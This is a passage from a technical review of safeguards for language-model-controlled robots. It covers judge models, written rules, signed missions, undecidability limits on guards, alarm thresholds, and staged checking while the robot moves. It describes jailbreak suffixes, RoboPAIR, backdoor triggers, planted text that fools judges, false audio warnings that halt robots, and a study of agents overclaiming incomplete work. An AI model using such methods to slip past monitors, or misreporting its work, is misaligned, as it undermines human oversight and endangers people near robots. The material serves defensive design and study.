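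A second model can judge outputs without a long delay. Wang and colleagues measured two newer judges, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, which their developers trained to recognise unsafe content. The judges added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task, while MADRA, in which several models debate each instruction, added 9.72 seconds. The two faster judges look for harm, though, and no one seems to have published equally fast results for checking whether a robot's command matches the order it was given.

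### When the planner and the judge make the same mistakes

A judge adds less protection if it tends to overlook the same hazards as the planner. Let p be the chance that the planner overlooks a hazard, q the chance that the judge does, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both overlook it is:

P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the planner and the judge each overlook 10% of hazards and their errors are independent, 1% of hazards get past both. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, 7.75% get past both, so the judge catches less than a quarter of the hazards the planner overlooks.

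No published study appears to have measured this correlation for a robot's planner and judge, but high correlations occur elsewhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, although different companies built them. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied a cheaper and faster kind of judge for grading work against set criteria, and found that it made many of the same errors as language models. Disagreement among the human graders may explain some of these shared errors.

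HarmPlan provides some evidence from robotics. Its six judges came from five companies, but all had their lowest recall on the same category, the loss of important items such as keys and wallets. Throwing away a wallet doesn't injure anyone or damage the house, so the judge has to recognise that the wallet matters to its owner.

More encouragingly, Khan and colleagues report that language models didn't favour their own plans when judging safety, although models often favour their own answers when grading them. They suggest this is because safety checks are more like applying explicit rules. The paper gives no figures for the finding. Even a judge that doesn't favour its own plans could share the planner's blind spots, and if it doesn't recognise a hazard, it will miss that hazard whichever model wrote the plan.

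The objection is weaker for backdoors. In the Purdue experiment, only the planner had the compromised add-on, so the trigger had no special meaning for the judge. A company that buys its planner and judge from the same supplier would lose some of this protection. For ordinary hazards, the most useful test would be to run the judge on plans that the company's own planner got wrong, because the judge's average score on a general dataset could be misleading.

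### When the judge reads the attack

Text that misleads the planner may also mislead the judge. One way to reduce this risk is to show the judge the plan instead of the order, but Wang and colleagues' results with a GPT-4o planner are mixed:

| Judge | Attack | Missed when reading the order | Missed when reading the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard | Fixed suffix | 7.7% | 40.4% |
| EMBGuard | RoboPAIR | 64.7% | 34.6% |
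| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Fixed suffix | 24.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | RoboPAIR | 14.8% | 40.6% |

The fixed suffix tells the planner to write out the steps even if it refuses in words. The suffix is itself a sign of an attack, but a judge that receives only the plan does not receive the suffix. EMBGuard did better against RoboPAIR when it read the plan, but Llama Guard did not. Reading the plan also increased false alarms. Llama Guard wrongly stopped 21.7% of safe tasks when it read GPT-4o's plans and 2.7% when it read the orders.

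Giving the judge a camera image made it miss more attacks. The share of attacks missed rose from 38.0% to 66.2% for EMBGuard when it read plans, and from 44.4% to 66.1% for Llama Guard. False alarms fell, so the image seems to have made the judges more lenient in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes the request look safer. None of these attacks altered the image, and a note planted in the camera's view could mislead the judge further.

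PROTEA's step-by-step judge never receives the user's order, so a jailbreak in the order can't reach it directly. RoboGuard protects its trusted model the same way. But a judge that doesn't have the order can't check whether the plan follows it.

A signed mission could resolve this conflict. The judge would receive the mission that the operator confirmed instead of the planner's full prompt, which mixes orders, signs and retrieved documents. The plan should also reach the judge in a fixed format, with only action names and object numbers, because a compromised planner could otherwise add a persuasive explanation. An attack could still reach the judge, for example if the vision software copies words from a sign into the scene description that the judge reads.

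### When the verdict changes

Judges' answers vary between runs, as planners' do, so a plan that a judge rejects once may pass on another try. Recent measurements of this variation differ widely. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's results for individual prompts changed when the researchers repeated the same test. The judge was choosing between answers from two almost equally good models, so many of the choices were close. The judge's overall scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, so a stable average doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable.

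*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found much less variation with a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which had to decide whether software agents had admitted that their reviews were incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. When verdicts differed, they usually differed on whether the agent had made a false claim or just failed to mention the gap.

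Repeated votes can reduce the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average, 11 votes were needed for the majority to have a 95% probability of matching the result of 50 votes. If each vote took 8 seconds, as in the Purdue experiment, 11 in a row would take almost a minute and a half. With a judge that takes 0.12 seconds, they would take about 1.3 seconds. Running the votes in parallel would save time but not computation. Voting also doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

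A judge's verdict can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, propose testing this by rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning. A reliable judge should give the same verdicts under both versions and become more or less strict only when the policy does. Judges differed by about a factor of ten on their measure, a gap that accuracy scores alone had not revealed. Switching to another judge can also change the verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave six models about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that the models often disagreed about the same input.

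Altaweel and colleagues ran each plan only once with each combination of judge and method, so the HarmPlan scores don't show how often a verdict would change if the run were repeated. An attacker who can keep submitting similar plans needs only one approval. A gate can limit this by upholding the first rejection until a person reviews it, instead of sending the same plan back to the judge.

### Judges or written rules

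Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows a direct comparison between judges and rules. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and no camera images:

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | Judge reads the order | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Judge reads the order | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
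| MADRA | Several models debate the order | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| AgentSpec | Ready-made rules | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | A model writes rules for the scene | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| RoboSafe | A model writes checks for each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Llama Guard and AgentSpec stopped similar shares of safe tasks, but Llama Guard intervened in about 60% of attacks and AgentSpec in only 20%. This supports the argument that a judge can recognise harms that nobody wrote down. RoboGuard rarely intervened but still reduced harm, which the researchers attribute to its replanning.

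The results depend on the planner as well as the guardrail. MADRA missed 22.1% of attacks with a GPT-4o planner and 47.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas Llama Guard's result hardly changed. The benchmark also somewhat favours judges, because it covers ten kinds of household risk, while AgentSpec had only general rules. A hospital could write much better rules for a robot that only delivers packages.

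Written rules also give the same answer every time, and a persuasive sentence can't change them. Liu and colleagues warn that large supervising models may be too slow for fast control. If a hazard is easy to define, such as exceeding a speed limit or entering a forbidden room, there is little reason to use a judge.

The two approaches can also work together. *LabGuard* (2026) turns laboratory rules written in ordinary language into checks that run while the robot works. In one example, the monitor blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite and release poisonous chlorine gas. A judge could help extend these rules by flagging hazards they don't cover, much as SafeGate requests new templates.

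In a combined system, the judge should be able to block a plan but not override a rule or approve a change to the mission. An attacker who fooled the judge would then remove only one layer of protection, because the robot would still have to obey the written rules and the signed mission.

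## Why language-model outputs cannot yet be validated in general

Signed missions, written rules and judge models each check part of what a robot is about to do. Even together they don't make a general validator, which could correctly decide whether the robot should carry out any given output from a language model. Some of the obstacles to building one are mathematical, while others come from the physical world and from the difficulty of writing down what people want.

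### What a complete validator would have to do

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines the problem for text. A policy divides all possible outputs into permitted and forbidden ones, and a guard is a program that passes or blocks each output. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, and permissiveness alone by passing everything.

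For a robot, the right verdict also depends on the mission M and on s, the true state of the robot and its surroundings. Let A(s, M) be the set of actions the robot should carry out in that state. An exact validator V would satisfy:

V(a, ŝ, M) = accept ⇔ a ∈ A(s, M)

Here a is the proposed action, s is the state, and ŝ is the validator's estimate of that state. The correct answer depends on s, but the validator has only ŝ. The validator also has to finish before the robot needs to act.

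The five questions about an output differ greatly in how much of this a checker can achieve:

| Question | What a complete answer requires | Is it achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | A grammar | Yes |
| Is it within the robot's limits? | A list of skills and a range for each value | Yes |
| Is it physically safe? | The true state, and a model that predicts what the action will do | Only as far as the sensors and the model are right |
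| Is it authorised? | A mission that covers the case, and a reliable record of who issued it | Yes for whatever the mission lists, no for whatever it leaves vague |
| Is it what the person meant? | A statement of the person's intent that software can test | No, because there is no agreed way to write one |

Questions of format and limits are decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, but a question about the user's intent may have no correct answer for a validator to find. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to clear a patient's table, which holds an empty cup, a pair of glasses and a half-finished crossword. The nurse probably wants the cup gone and the glasses left, but may not have thought about the crossword at all.

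Software can enforce a list of objects that the nurse has signed, but Amer and colleagues point out that enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't show it was the right one. They also warn that blocking more outputs isn't necessarily safer, because a blocked output might have contained a warning or a remedy. For example, a hospital robot that refuses a delivery may be keeping medicine from a patient.

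### Programs that no checker can fully classify

When a robot runs code written by its model, even a precise policy can be impossible to enforce exactly. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) base their argument on Rice's theorem (1953). By this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A filter that judged all generated programs by their behaviour would need such an algorithm.

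*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the reason with a program that tests whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it performs a forbidden action. The program is safe only if every such number is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture has no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but it has no known proof either, and a checker that certified this program would have to settle it.

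The general proof replaces the search for a counterexample with an arbitrary computation. The program runs the computation and misbehaves if and only if the computation finishes. A checker that could classify all such programs could determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved by any algorithm.

If a program violates a prohibition such as "never enter the private office", running it will eventually reveal the violation, but no run without a violation, however long, proves that one will never occur. Pérez-Acle proves that for a requirement such as "answer every request eventually", no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies, or noncompliance for every program that doesn't.

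Amer and colleagues extend the argument beyond programs. If a model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This holds even if the guard is itself a language model.

These theorems rule out a guarantee for every program, but they don't give an error rate. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Missed unsafe programs are therefore rare among random programs, but an attacker doesn't choose programs at random, and for any test of fixed length there are programs that misbehave after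 it ends.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A limit on running time also makes the question decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit and observe what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must do about as much work on some programs as running them would take. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

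Robots add another difficulty, because a program that reacts to its sensors can run differently for each sequence of readings. If the program reads one yes-or-no sensor every second for ten minutes, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A checker can merge sequences that leave the robot in the same state, but that helps only if the number of states is small enough to check.

### Filters with too little information or time

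Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about text of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible way, and that the filter doesn't know which rewritings the reader can undo. Any acceptable text could then be a rewritten version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. They note that existing models may not follow instructions well enough to meet this demanding assumption.

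This theorem has little relevance to a robot's motor commands. The controller interprets "drive to Station 103" in one fixed way, which the validator's designer knows, and can't extract a second meaning from it. The theorem becomes relevant again if the robot passes free text to a person or another language model.

A filter may also lack the computing time to find a correct answer, even when one exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove this separately for input filters and output filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve.

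The result on input filters is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a set of prompts harmful to it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The speed condition is realistic because companies usually make filters far smaller than the models they protect. The variety condition could fail for a robot that takes its orders from a short menu.

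According to the result on output filters, there are models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires the harm itself to be hard to judge, for example because it appears only in the long term. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine.

Both results show only that filters fail for some models. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. It also argues that some actions can be judged only by carrying them out, which a gate cannot do because it has to decide beforehand. The output theorem does not prevent a gate from checking a destination against a list, because that check is easy. It could matter for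 a care robot whose small daily decisions affect a patient's health over months.

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of what a system of rules can prove. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026 and noted that it does not show attackers how to find prompts that defeat the guardrails.

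Some narrow rules can't be broken. If a gate accepts only twenty fixed commands, a prompt may influence which one the model picks, but it can't make the gate accept a command outside that list. Amer and colleagues likewise stress that particular policies can be enforced exactly.

### From generated code to twenty actions

Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for the undecidability theorems to apply. The model must write in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The policy must concern what the program does, not just its text. Every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. A robot that runs unrestricted Python can meet all three conditions, but one that can only pick from a list of twenty actions fails the first.

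Suppose each action takes one argument with ten possible values, such as ten destinations or ten speeds. That makes 200 possible commands, few enough for a developer to review by hand. Plans are another matter, because the number of possible plans grows with every step. If a computer can check a million plans per second, checking all plans of a given length takes this long:

| Steps | Plans without arguments (20 actions) | Time | Plans with arguments (200 commands) | Time |
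|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.008 seconds | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 seconds | 320 billion | 3.7 days |
| 6 | 64 million | 64 seconds | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 2 years |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 7 hours | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 81,000 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 119 days | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3.2 billion years |

Checking every state is much faster than checking every plan. Suppose the robot can be in 20 places, and ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its lid is closed, describe everything else that matters. There are 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 states. Trying all 200 commands in each state takes about 4.1 million checks, or four seconds at the same speed, and covers plans of every length. But each extra fact doubles the work, so with 40 facts it would take about 139 years. Continuous positions and moving people can't be listed this way unless the designer simplifies them.

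A developer needs this exhaustive check only to guarantee in advance that no plan can break a rule. While the robot is working, the gate has to check only the plan it receives, so a ten-step plan needs about ten checks.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for text, limiting the model to a small set of approved templates. A developer can examine every template, but the restriction also excludes many safe outputs, and any blanks in the templates need their own checks. On a robot, a single action such as say(text) would bring back the problem of judging free text.

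Tests on software agents support restricting what a model can do. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates on an agent's tool calls. In one set of 288 test cases, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122, and the gate blocked all 122. Each decision took about 3 microseconds and needed no language model. The attacks had a clear goal, such as sending something to the attacker's account, which is easier to define than a dangerous robot movement.

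A designer can also allow code but accept only programs that a checker can prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it can't prove they are safe. Another option is to check actions while the program runs. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on particular actions, even for arbitrary code, if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. On a robot, such a monitor can refuse an order to open the gripper but can't stop a box that is already falling.

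### Obstacles that a short list of actions does not remove

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for software agents that take three inputs:

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

The state matters even more for a robot, since the same command can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The worked example has only 200 commands but 4.1 million combinations of command and state, and someone has to write rules that correctly cover every combination. A software gate can look up the exact contents of a database, while a robot has to estimate its surroundings. Unlike AuthGuard-R, these software gates let the action go ahead if they crash.

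The estimate of the surroundings often comes from the same sensors that the planner uses. In the notation of Gong and colleagues, a perception module P turns the state s into an observation o = P(s), and both the planner and the policy module depend on that observation. Now suppose two states look the same to the robot:

P(s₁) = P(s₂)

Two situations can look the same to a robot, such as a shadow and a hole that both appear as a dark patch on the floor. Driving forward is safe in one and dangerous in the other, but a validator that has only this observation must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A stronger judge model or a faster computer can't solve this problem, because the observation doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. A depth sensor could, because it gives different readings for a shadow and a hole.

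A planner and a validator that share sensors can also make the same mistake at the same time. If the vision software labels the hole as a shadow, the planner proposes driving over it and the validator accepts the plan. Yang, Gao and Rao (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, describe a similar risk on roads. Slight changes to an image might make a model mistake stopping for driving, and later modules that check physical quantities may not detect the error. The paper is a commentary that reports no experiments, but it identifies a weakness in any validator that relies on the first module's description of the scene.

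Effects also accumulate over steps. Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres from the edge of a table, and the robot may push it up to 5 centimetres at a time. A gate that checks each push separately will accept six in a row, which takes the cup to the edge. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses gates that prevent this kind of problem with a running total, using the example of a daily limit on payments. For the cup, the gate would accept a push of length v only if:

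D + v ≤ c

Here D is the distance the cup has already moved towards the edge and c is the limit. With c set at 20 centimetres, the gate accepts four pushes of 5 centimetres and rejects the fifth. This works well if the designer has thought of the right quantity to add up, but nobody can write a counter for every way small actions might combine.

Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that someone can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces of text. A filter that judges each piece separately has no access to the others, much like the monitors on individual robots in the simulated surveillance mission.

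Some rules can't be enforced by checking one action at a time. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy exactly only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and the gate can determine which histories are still acceptable. "Release every package after picking it up" fails the first condition because no single step breaks it. Blocking every pickup would stop legitimate deliveries. Adding a deadline would let a monitor detect the failure, but blocking commands still couldn't make the robot release the package.

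### Restricting the model or accepting a measured error rate

One response to these limits is to restrict the model to outputs narrow enough for software to check. Yang, Gao and Rao suggest using language models as advisers and leaving execution to conventional controllers that engineers can verify. Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat filtering as a security problem, with controls on who and what can use each tool, instead of relying on better classifiers.

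The advantage is that the guarantee holds however clever the attacker's prompt is. Pérez-Acle also advises on how to write requirements for generated programs. A checker can verify that a program does something specific, such as recording a signed confirmation before it acts, but it can't verify for every program that a forbidden event will never happen. However, the signed confirmation doesn't show that later actions are safe.

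Restricting a robot to a list of approved actions makes it less flexible. A delivery robot may need only a few skills, but a robot that helps in a kitchen would need a very long list. The designer could shorten the list by making the actions more general, but approving "move the hand to this position" does little to ensure that the robot will cut bread and not a person. This problem is extreme for vision-language-action models, because they produce small movements that can each be within limits while the task as a whole is harmful.

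The alternative is to let the model handle open-ended tasks and measure how often it fails. Amer and colleagues recommend this where a policy depends on meaning or effect. They would replace "the system must never do X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. NIST similarly recommends constant testing by people who try to break the system, regular updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. The goal is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

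A low rate can still mean frequent harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a fleet of 100 robots that each carry out 1,000 actions a day will cause harm ten times a day on average. Ray identifies further weaknesses in statistical guarantees. The guarantees, like conformal thresholds, hold only if new cases resemble the recorded ones. A gate can meet a limit on missed violations by blocking everything. Because a block changes what the model proposes next, error rates measured on recordings made without the gate may not hold once the gate is in use.

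Ray also shows that any given set of information has a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, which no combination of judges using only that information can beat. For a robot with one camera, adding a depth sensor may therefore help more than adding a third judge model.

Designers can use both approaches in the same robot, with exact checks for destinations and speed limits, and measured error rates for recognising packages or interpreting a vague order. The two views conflict most over tasks that are dangerous and impossible to list in advance, such as helping a frail patient out of bed. People who favour restriction would not let the robot do that task until someone can define and check safe movements. People who accept statistical assurance would allow it once the measured risk was low enough, perhaps lower than the risk with the help now available. The theorems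 don't settle this disagreement because they don't determine how much risk is acceptable to the patient or who should decide.

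## Setting alarm thresholds, responding to alarms and testing the detector

Anyone who accepts a measured error rate for a robot has to decide how low it must be. For an intrusion detector, the false-alarm rate usually matters more than the detection rate, because legitimate commands far outnumber attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer systems. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks. People who ignore it expect most alarms from an accurate detector to be real. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is:

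P(attack | alarm) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a robot issues 2,000 commands a day and one command in 100,000 is malicious, or one every 50 days. The detector catches 95% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. In 50 days it raises about 1,000 false alarms, or 20 a day, and probably one real one. On average, about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Catching every attack would improve that only to about one in 1,000.

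For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal, so the false-alarm rate must be:

F = bD / (1 − b) ≈ 0.0000095

That is about one legitimate command in 105,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 a day | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 a day | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 5 days | 8.7% |
| 1 in 105,000 | One every 53 days | 50% |

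An operator can only guess at the base rate of malicious commands, which may rise suddenly when someone targets the site. If an attacker sends two malicious commands a day, about 9% of alarms from the original detector are real. An alarm therefore deserves more attention soon after a confirmed attack than in a quiet month.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. The detector trained on ROSPaCe missed about 95% of attacks on ROS 2 when limited to one false alarm per 10,000 data points. A conformal threshold for one false alarm per 105,000 legitimate commands would also require recording about 105,000 such commands, or 53 days of normal operation.

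Another option is to raise an alarm only when two different checks both indicate an intrusion. If each has the original error rates and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and the detection rate to about 90%. The false-alarm rate would probably improve less if the two checks shared a camera or a language model.

A gate that compares destinations with a signed mission doesn't make random errors, but it can still reject more legitimate changes than attacks. If staff redirect a delivery once a week without signing a new mission, and an attacker tries the same thing every 50 days, about one rejection in eight comes from an attack.

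### Alarms per command and per mission

Suppose the robot's 2,000 daily commands make up 40 missions of 50 commands each, and each attack is a single malicious command. One mission in 2,000 then contains an attack. If the detector gives one verdict per mission, with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, it raises a false alarm about every two and a half days, and about one alarm in 22 is real.

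For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate now has to be about one mission in 2,100. This allows one false alarm every 53 days, the same as a rate of one command in 105,000, even though the per-mission rate is 50 times higher.

The change helps only if the detector judges each mission as a whole. If it checks every command separately and flags a mission when any command fails, false alarms add up as they did for PROTEA's step-by-step judge. It would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, of legitimate missions, which is almost 16 a day. A buyer told that a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate therefore needs to ask whether that means 1% of commands, missions or something else.

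A detector that judges a whole mission may also raise an alarm too late to prevent harm. The robot could use quick checks on individual commands to decide what to block, and a slower score for the whole mission to decide what a person should investigate.

### How far the robot travels during a check

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. A robot may be moving when an alarm occurs, which makes waiting harder.

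If a robot travels at speed v while a check takes t seconds, and then brakes at a rate of a, the distance it needs is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared travels t + 0.5 metres before it stops, where t is the time the check takes in seconds. If the check takes more than half a second, the robot covers most of that distance before it starts braking.

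In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) timed several models from a small computer suitable for a drone. The table combines their average times with two checks from other systems.

| Check | Time | Distance at 1 metre per second, before braking |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy for a software agent (NOMOS) | 3 microseconds | 0.003 millimetres |
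| Small language model compares the scene with past ones | 0.028 seconds | 2.8 centimetres |
| Larger model (Mistral) used in the same way | 0.32 seconds | 32 centimetres |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons about the scene | 3.1 seconds | 3.1 metres |
| Second model compares the command with the order | 8 to 9 seconds | 8 to 9 metres |
| GPT-4 reasons about the scene | 18.9 seconds | 18.9 metres |

Designers should plan for slow answers as well as average ones. GPT-4's response times had a standard deviation of almost 4 seconds, so an answer could easily take 25 seconds.

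The robot can start moving during a check if it can still stop before the result affects where it should go. Suppose the routes to Stations 101 and 103 share a corridor for 10 metres before they divide. If the robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake, the check can take up to 9.5 seconds. If the check hasn't finished by then, the robot should stop at the junction and wait.

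The gate must hold back any command whose effect is immediate or irreversible, such as opening a gripper over a hard floor, switching on a stove or sending a camera image to someone outside the building. It must also hold back any movement that would bring the robot close to a person before the check ends. It should never delay a command to stop.

Holding back each of a robot's 2,000 daily commands for an 8-second check would add 4.4 hours of delay a day. Applying the check only to the main goal of each of its 40 daily missions would add about 5 minutes.

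### Keeping a way out while a slow model decides

Sinha and colleagues' AESOP system pairs a fast detector with a slower language model. When the detector flags a scene as unusual, the language model assesses whether it is dangerous while the robot follows a path from which it can still reach safety.

For the fast stage, a small language model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares the new embedding, eₜ, with embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. The simplest version of the score is:

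s = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · eₜ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eₜ‖)

The fraction equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a score near −1 means the scene closely resembles a recorded one. In the tests, the detector raised an alarm when a scene scored higher than 95% of the normal recordings. Its accuracy depended more on the variety of objects and situations in the recordings than on how many recordings there were.

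The team tested the system on a delivery drone. Its planning software calculates several paths at once. One continues the mission, and each of the others ends at a safe landing place, such as an open field. These recovery paths must be identical for the first K steps, where K covers the longest time the slow model should need. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and then takes the branch the model picks. If the model finds no danger, the drone resumes its mission.

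In simulation, the drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second and the software allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. The drone reached the landing place the model chose in all 500 scenarios. A planner that kept recovery paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery path only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

The 100% result measures the drone's ability to follow the model's decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test on written descriptions, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of unusual but harmless ones. When the team queried GPT-4 from the drone's computer, it took more than 12 times as long as the simulation allowed. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer arrives in time, so if it is late, a robot with this design should go to a safe place without waiting for it.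 Newer models may be faster and more accurate.

With this threshold, the fast detector flags about 5% of ordinary scenes. At the same rate, 2,000 commands a day would produce 100 false alarms, far too many if each one stopped the robot. In AESOP, a false alarm only slows the robot briefly unless the second model wrongly confirms it. If that model confirmed 10% of these false alarms, the robot would still make ten unnecessary recoveries a day.

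Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on hazards, such as a burning rooftop, not on attackers. A forged closure notice might look normal enough to pass the fast detector. The slow model works from a text description of the scene, so planted words could influence it too. The planning method would still be useful with other checks. After an authorisation gate rejects Station 103, for example, the hospital robot could drive to a waiting bay while the nurse decides.

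### Choosing a response

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and how much the response costs. If p is the share of alarms that are real, H the harm that a response would prevent and C the cost of responding to a false alarm, a response is worthwhile when:

pH > (1 − p)C

With the original detector, p is about 1 in 1,054, so H must be more than 1,053 times C. A stop that delays work by two minutes is worthwhile only if the attack would delay it by more than 35 hours. A slowdown that delays work by five seconds is worthwhile if the attack would delay it by more than about an hour and a half. A possible injury could justify a stop even when p is this low.

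| Response | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block the command | The rest of the mission can continue | An earlier command may still be running |
| Replan | The robot may still finish its task | The planner may read the same malicious text again |
| Slow down | A person or a slower check has more time | The robot may continue with a malicious plan |
| Stop | Most dangerous movements end | Stopping may itself be dangerous, or be what the attacker wants |
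| Ask a person | Someone can settle whether a change is authorised | People are slow and get tired of false alarms |

If a command specifies an unauthorised destination, the robot should usually block it and ask the nurse. If an unknown device has changed the model's standing instructions, the robot should stop taking commands from the model, because every later plan is suspect. Before replanning, the software should remove the suspect text from the prompt and from memory. It should also limit the number of replanning attempts, or an attacker could keep the planner busy indefinitely.

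Halving the robot's speed from 1 to 0.5 metres per second doubles the time before it reaches a given point and cuts its braking distance by three quarters, from 50 to 12.5 centimetres.

Stopping can be unsafe if a robot is blocking a fire exit, holding a hot pan or supporting a patient. Its designers therefore need to define a safe way to stop for each task, which might include putting an object down or moving out of a doorway.

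The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires that a machine's stop control have priority over its start controls and that the machine not drop anything it is holding. Restarting generally takes a deliberate action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. After a suspected intrusion, requiring a person's approval to restart would be safer.

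People can check only a limited number of alarms. If each of the 20 daily false alarms takes three minutes to check, one robot takes up an hour of someone's day. A fleet of 50 robots would take up 50 hours a day, so most alarms would go unread.

### When stopping the robot is the attack

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies false warnings that make a robot stop. In its simulation, a home robot's model receives a picture of a room, a conversation and a transcript of nearby sounds, then chooses one of 25 actions. The attacker adds a short warning to the transcript, for example through a hidden loudspeaker or a compromised speech-recognition service. The warning contains no harmful request, so the model has no reason to refuse.

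The researchers tested four models with 15 warnings. These are some of the results for a single warning, averaged over all the models and versions of the robot's instructions:

| Type of warning | Share of trials in which the robot stopped |
|---|---|
| Most effective direct order to stop | 33.9% |
| Overheating inside the motor | 10.9% |
| Spill on the floor | 2.4% |
| Child approaching | 2.0% |

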